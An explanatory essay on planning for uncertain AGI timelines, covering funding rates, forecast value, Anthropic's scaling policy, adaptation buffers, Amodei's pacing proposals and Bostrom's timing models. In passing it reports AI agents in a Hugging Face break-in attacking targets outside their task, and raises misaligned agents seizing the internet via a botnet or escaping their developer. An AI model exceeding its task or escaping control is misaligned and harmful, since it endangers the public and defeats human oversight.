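Funders face the same choice when they decide how fast to spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how quickly funders who want AGI to go well should spend their money. They tentatively recommended that these funders collectively spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends 5% of its remaining money each year still has 60% after ten years, while one that spends 35% has about 1%.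 The lower rate keeps a large reserve in case AGI arrives late, but the higher rate makes sense only for a funder who expects most of the useful opportunities to come soon.

### Planning on broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning across the whole range of dates, using Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time as an illustration. The forecast, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in 65% of cases.

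Ord criticises ministers who hear that experts are uncertain and then pick the date that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least prepared for it.

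Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, sees the same gap among funders outside AI. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to animal protein, is about 70% confident that grantmakers in fields like this should do more to prepare. For example, a 15-year programme of laboratory research may be poor value if AI can do the work much faster after five years.

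Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI's risks. He suspects that they are betting on early arrival instead of hedging, which would leave too little effort for projects that need more than five years, such as founding an organisation, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to ask people to pledge part of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members by 2026. About ten years ago Ord had to ask the researcher Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

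Ord used to think AI was too close for him to write another book, since it takes about five years to plan, write and publish one and for it to influence readers. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Even if the book were worthless in that case, its expected value would still be 80% of what it would be if AI were no concern.

The calculation is sound, but the result depends heavily on Ord's forecast. Someone who gives transformative AI a 60% chance within five years should expect the book to keep only 40% of its value. Even so, if the book would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative, it remains the better choice until the chance of early arrival passes two-thirds. The quick alternative may also have extra value now because few people are doing such work, which Ord says can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.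 Weighing these factors, he guesses that when someone's best option needs five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

Taking late arrival seriously also affects how people do their work. By 2035 a market crash could have ruined today's leading AI companies, or high unemployment could have transformed public opinion. Ord therefore recommends relying less on the details of today's world and being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever is now in charge. He also advises against making statements that would discredit warnings about AI if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

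Nobody has measured how much safety work is aimed at each timeline, so it is hard to tell whether Ord is right that people bet too heavily on early arrival. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* gives the opposite impression, that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. Both could be partly right if people talk mostly about short timelines while doing research that needs long ones.

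### The objection that timelines distract

Some people think the debate about AI timelines gets too much attention. They argue that if AI could cause a catastrophe within the lifetime of people alive today, such AI is equally dangerous whether it arrives in 5 years or 20, and preparation should start now in either case.

In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development until it is safe, argues on practical grounds that people should choose work that makes sense on any timeline, because they have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close. The essay describes people who drop a promising project because its best results might not come until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median date for AI's arrival as a deadline, forgetting that the project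 would have achieved something before then and that AI has an even chance of arriving later.

Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, had made a milder case in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022). He thought timelines deserved far more study than a random topic, but that many people were too optimistic about how useful the research could be. He later changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers act only when they see a situation as urgent.

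The most useful actions depend on when powerful AI arrives, even though the danger may be the same. If it is 20 years away, a university can found a department and staff it with people who are now at school. If it is two years away, only people who already have the skills can help, and they will have to use existing methods. Even a campaign for a pause, which the essay presents as useful on any timeline, has to decide whether to spend its money on persuading this year's legislators or the next generation of voters.

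The objection is much stronger against small revisions. In the charity example, the same project is better at any forecast from 0% to 39%. A planner who follows every new forecast will mostly learn things that should not change the plan, and each change of plan wastes some of the work already done.

The PauseAI US essay also objects that people almost never measure timelines by what they can still do. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) tries to fix this by replacing the arrival date with the spread of dates on which the most important decisions about AI are made. Governments and companies have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others around the time AI becomes dangerous, and still others later, when people decide how to use its capabilities.

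For example, someone might consider spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the stated median date, they would accomplish the same amount by then either way, with seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it.

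To improve on this, tlevin multiplies Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the important decisions will fall by how much one person's work is likely to matter in each period.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |

If leverage were the same throughout, starting work immediately would score 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to 2036, and taking the degree would score slightly more, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the leverage figures included, starting work immediately scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, because the student would be in class during the years when work has the most leverage.

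The leverage figures come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. However, starting work immediately is better than the degree as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following years, so the true figure could be well below 3 without changing the answer. The result is more sensitive to what the student gains. With the table's leverage figures, the degree would tie with starting work immediately if it doubled the person's effectiveness, or if it improved it by 40% and the student could keep doing useful work at 60% of the normal rate during the course.

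## Preparing without knowing the date

A better forecast helps only if it comes in time and could change what somebody does. Its value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning the answer before choosing. For a simple version of the timelines problem, one line of algebra gives that value.

### What a better forecast is worth

A city can spend c to prepare for a danger from advanced AI. The danger arrives early with probability p, and if the city is unprepared when that happens, it loses L. Assume that preparation works completely, and that if the danger comes late, the city can postpone the work at no cost.

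Without a forecast, preparing costs c whatever happens, and not preparing costs pL on average. A sensible city picks the cheaper option and expects to pay min(c, pL), the smaller of the two. With a perfect forecast it would prepare only if the danger was coming early, and would expect to pay pc. The forecast is therefore worth

min(c, pL) − pc

In the table, c is 10 and L is 100. The last column is for a forecaster who is right 80% of the time.

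| Chance of early arrival | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of one that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't prepare | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | Don't prepare | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 5.4 |
| 20% | Prepare | 8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Prepare | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | Prepare | 1 | 0 |

Knowing whether rapid AI progress is near is most valuable when its probability is 10%, because the two options then cost the same and the city could easily choose the wrong one. At 90%, the city should prepare anyway, so a perfect forecast would help only in the unlikely case that the work would be wasted.

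The imperfect forecaster loses value much faster. If the city starts with a 50% estimate of early arrival, hearing "late" would lower that estimate to 20%, and preparing is still cheaper at 20%. The city would prepare whatever the forecaster said, so it should pay nothing for the forecast. Nobody has a track record of predicting when advanced AI will arrive that would justify assuming even 80% accuracy.

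Waiting for the answer can also use up the lead time. If a perfect forecast has a chance w of coming too late to act on, a city that waits for it expects to pay

p × [(1 − w) × c + w × L]

If early arrival has a 20% chance, waiting beats preparing at once only if w is below 44%. That threshold falls to 11% when the chance is 50%, and to about 1% when it is 90%. A company that needs several years to build a secure data centre can't rely on a forecast that becomes trustworthy only a year before the danger.

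For some privacy measures, such as deleting unused server logs, a forecast is almost no help. Replacing the encryption on medical records breaks the assumption that delay is harmless. Waiting always carries some risk, because eavesdroppers may be recording the hospital's messages in the meantime to decrypt later.

### Two ways to be wrong

In 1980, David Collingridge, the British scholar who described the Collingridge dilemma, recommended making choices that are easy to reverse rather than trying to forecast technology better. He also recommended watching for signs that those choices were mistaken. Using cryptography that can be swapped out is a good example of such a choice.

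The International AI Safety Reports describe a similar problem as the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits for strong evidence may not get it until a disaster has happened. Sudden jumps in capability make the dilemma worse because they may leave very little time between the first good evidence and the harm.

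Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon, because the harms could be enormous and irreversible. In the city example, this means L is so much larger than c that even a small p justifies acting. If L is a thousand times c, the city should prepare whenever the chance of early arrival is above 0.1%.

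That reasoning is persuasive for cheap, effective measures. It needs more care with expensive ones. Bengio and colleagues, for example, ask big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The reasoning also depends on how well the preparation works. If spending 10 reduced a loss of 100 by only 5%, the city would save at most 5, so the spending would be a mistake even if the danger were certain.

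Early safety work can fail because the dangerous systems don't exist yet. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for one, would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. The essay compares slowing down to study their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The comparison works for research on how models misbehave, but it is a weaker reason to delay other preparation. Secure buildings, trained inspectors and new laws take years and do not depend on having a dangerous model to examine.

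Rules can also come too early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that early regulation, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he also thinks a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, and most current forecasts put rapid AI progress sooner than that.

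Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic early measures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as better software defences, reports of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

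They object that restricting who may build powerful AI would leave the technology with a handful of companies. Society would then depend on those companies making no serious mistakes, and power would be more concentrated. In the city's calculation, c therefore includes more than wasted work, because a drastic measure taken too early could itself make the city less safe.

The doubling of Anthropic's pace is little evidence of how fast hospitals or law firms will change, so it does not refute their view. It is a bigger problem for their confidence that there will be time to adapt, because an AI system that escapes from its developer can act before anyone adopts it.

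In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most alarming. Both sides agreed that very advanced AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that governments should get better at tracking the industry, and that transparency and audits would help. A government could therefore pursue these measures without deciding which side is right about the date.

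Warnings that name a year have another drawback, because the year may pass without a disaster. If experts rightly tell a government to prepare for a 20% chance of disaster by a certain date, nothing will happen four times out of five. If they issue three such warnings about independent dangers, there is a 51% chance that all three dates will pass without a disaster, and many people will conclude that the experts were wrong every time.

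Critics may call a forecast wrong before the predicted year has passed. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer" narratives had been wrong because no rapid take-off had occurred, although the best-known take-off scenario had placed it in 2027.

### Commitments tied to capabilities

Preparation can be tied to AI capabilities instead of dates. Bengio and colleagues want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such laws exist, they ask companies for if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once AI reaches a stated capability. Two officials who disagree by twenty years about timelines can both support such a promise, because the one who expects slow progress also expects the promise to require little of companies for a long time.

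Karnofsky compares companies' early commitments to a rough first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. On this view, critics should worry less about how rigorous the first commitments are than about how often a company revises them and whether it settles the questions they left open.

Anthropic was the first to seriously try the idea. Its policy, which GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, dates from September 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels: AI that can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and AI that causes "dramatic acceleration", meaning a doubled pace. By then, as Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development.

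In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe it had reached this point. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a message that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not announce this until 10 November.

Most of this dispute was about how to read the threshold. METR's plausible range for the speed-up extended well below and well above 2, so the data could not settle whether the threshold had been met. The answer also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts or only the part that AI caused. A company could report "nearly double" or "clearly below double" from the same figures.

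Anthropic could have avoided some of this by promising to act as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling. That rule would probably have taken effect months earlier, but with more false alarms. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues favour wide safety margins because tests can reveal a model's dangerous capabilities but can't reliably rule them out.

A company that uses a capability threshold to decide when to start preparing still has to allow for lead time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 100 points on some index, models gain one point a month, and the safeguard takes 12 months to install. The company has to start at 88 points. If the pace doubles, it has to start at 76. If it keeps the threshold at 88, it will finish the safeguard six months after the danger begins, even if it starts the day its models reach 88.

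Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without publishing the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that it did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level.

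Version 3 of the policy, published in 2026, moved further from binding promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The promises are therefore least dependable in a close race, when outsiders most need them. GovAI's researchers think being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

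### Time before a capability spreads

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested another way to plan. A new capability usually appears first in a few very expensive models, and cheaper ones match it later. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use it to build defences instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently. Nobody has to predict when the capability will appear, because the buffer begins when it does.

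The buffer's length depends on how far behind other developers are. The most important of these developers make open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 Amodei said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average.

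A few months is enough for some useful work. For example, Anthropic's partners strengthened their cyber defences before the general release of its Mythos-class models. Passing a law or replacing encryption takes longer, so work on them has to begin before the capability appears.

Faster progress can lengthen or shorten the buffer. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one point of capability a month, and the follower is nine months behind. If only the leader speeds up, to two points a month, the follower will be 21 months behind after a year. If both speed up to that rate, it will be only four and a half months behind. It is quite plausible that both will speed up, since followers can also use AI in their research, copy published methods and train their models on the answers of leaders' models. If someone steals the leader's weights, the buffer ends at once.

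People also have to know that their time to prepare has started. If a company tests a model in private for four months and tells nobody what it can do, defenders elsewhere lose nearly half of a nine-month buffer.

Some dangers leave no buffer. A misaligned system could do harm while still inside the company that built it, before any competitor catches up. Existing models can also unmask people who post under false names, and no new defence would recover the posts that strangers have saved.

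### Slowing down on purpose

If preparations take longer than the time available, companies and governments can try to make more time. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could catch up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

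Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

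The heads of several rival companies agreed. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, and saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

The critics had different complaints. Sacks said that companies that did not want to build superintelligence could simply agree not to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the market leaders of wanting to form a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that racing for market share is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning.

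The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not slow AI development.

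On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

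Such a limit does not depend on a forecast, because it has more effect as AI research gets faster. The table shows how many new models a company could build in a year if each model built the next after a required wait.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

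Anthropic's own rule makes little difference at the slowest pace in the table, but at the fastest pace a 90-day wait removes nine-tenths of the models. These figures overstate the effect, since a company could keep using its older models to develop the next one during the wait. The rule also limits how often models improve, but not how much each new model improves.

Amodei's proposed law would also let regulators block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He does not say where those thresholds should be, and Anthropic's experience suggests that setting them may be the hardest part of writing the law.

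Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a small lead limits how much one company can slow progress alone. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only three months, because a competitor then takes the lead. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

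Some critics consider Amodei's proposal far too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei offers no safeguard against the officials who would have the power to stop AI projects.

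#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in much more detail how a long slowdown might happen. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, a year before AI research would otherwise have been fully automated, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Neither country would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The group thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records would lead to many of the others.

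Plan A also has a deadline, because going too slowly is dangerous. Arms agreements tend to collapse. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system may eventually need so little equipment that inspectors could never find it all.

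The plan's greatest weakness is its 2029 starting date. Much of the equipment for monitoring data centres does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's own forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come two years too late, and even a government that ordered the equipment today might not have it in time. The group does say it wants something like Plan A soon, because it does not know how much time remains.

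#### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths that would occur during a delay, which most arguments for delay leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligent AI might prevent many of these deaths by finding cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

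In the simplest version of the argument, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

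The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The simplified figures below illustrate the reasoning. They assume that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, and that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year during the wait.

| Years of delay | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of surviving both |
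|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 95.1% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 88.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |

The best delay is three years. Two or five years would be nearly as good, but ten would be worse than no delay. With a starting risk of 5%, any delay of a year or more would reduce people's chances. Bostrom's fuller models give similar results. The best delay is a few months or years in most cases, but much longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

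Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile. The models also depend on the pace of safety research, which nobody can measure well.

If we accept Bostrom's assumptions, his results conflict less with Amodei's proposal than they first appear to. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is within Bostrom's range. They differ more about when to use the time. Bostrom would often hurry towards AGI and pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. Pausing at that point could leave a company holding an extremely dangerous model while its rivals catch up, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

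The most useful part of Bostrom's paper for planners who don't know the date is its discussion of testing. In one model, nobody knows whether a new system's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the chance of failing each test equals the remaining risk. A system with a constant 50% risk would pass three tests in a row only about one time in eight, while one with a 5% risk would do so about six times in seven. The best plan is a rule that allows an early launch if the tests go well and a long delay if they don't. However, three passes would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The rule is also worthless if the people in charge launch regardless of the results.

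### Dates and conditions in December 2026

Governments have so far found it easier to set dates than conditions. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. On 3 December the White House announced when the companies would carry out parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table also includes NIST's statement on encryption from the same day.

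| Commitment | Date | Depends on what AI can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | No |
| Announce a process for monitoring models' alignment | 31 December 2026 | No |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | No |
| Have a board committee review compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 | No |
| Retire older encryption sooner | Not yet set | No |

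Fixed dates suit most of these measures. An auditor is useful however fast AI advances, and a company can't easily dispute whether a deadline such as 31 December has passed. The dates are also close enough to matter even if the shortest forecasts are right. But the accord has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) points out, and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

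None of the five commitments requires a company to do more if its models suddenly improve. If the pace of AI research doubled again in January, the auditors might be the first outsiders to notice, but what happened next would still depend on each company's own policy.
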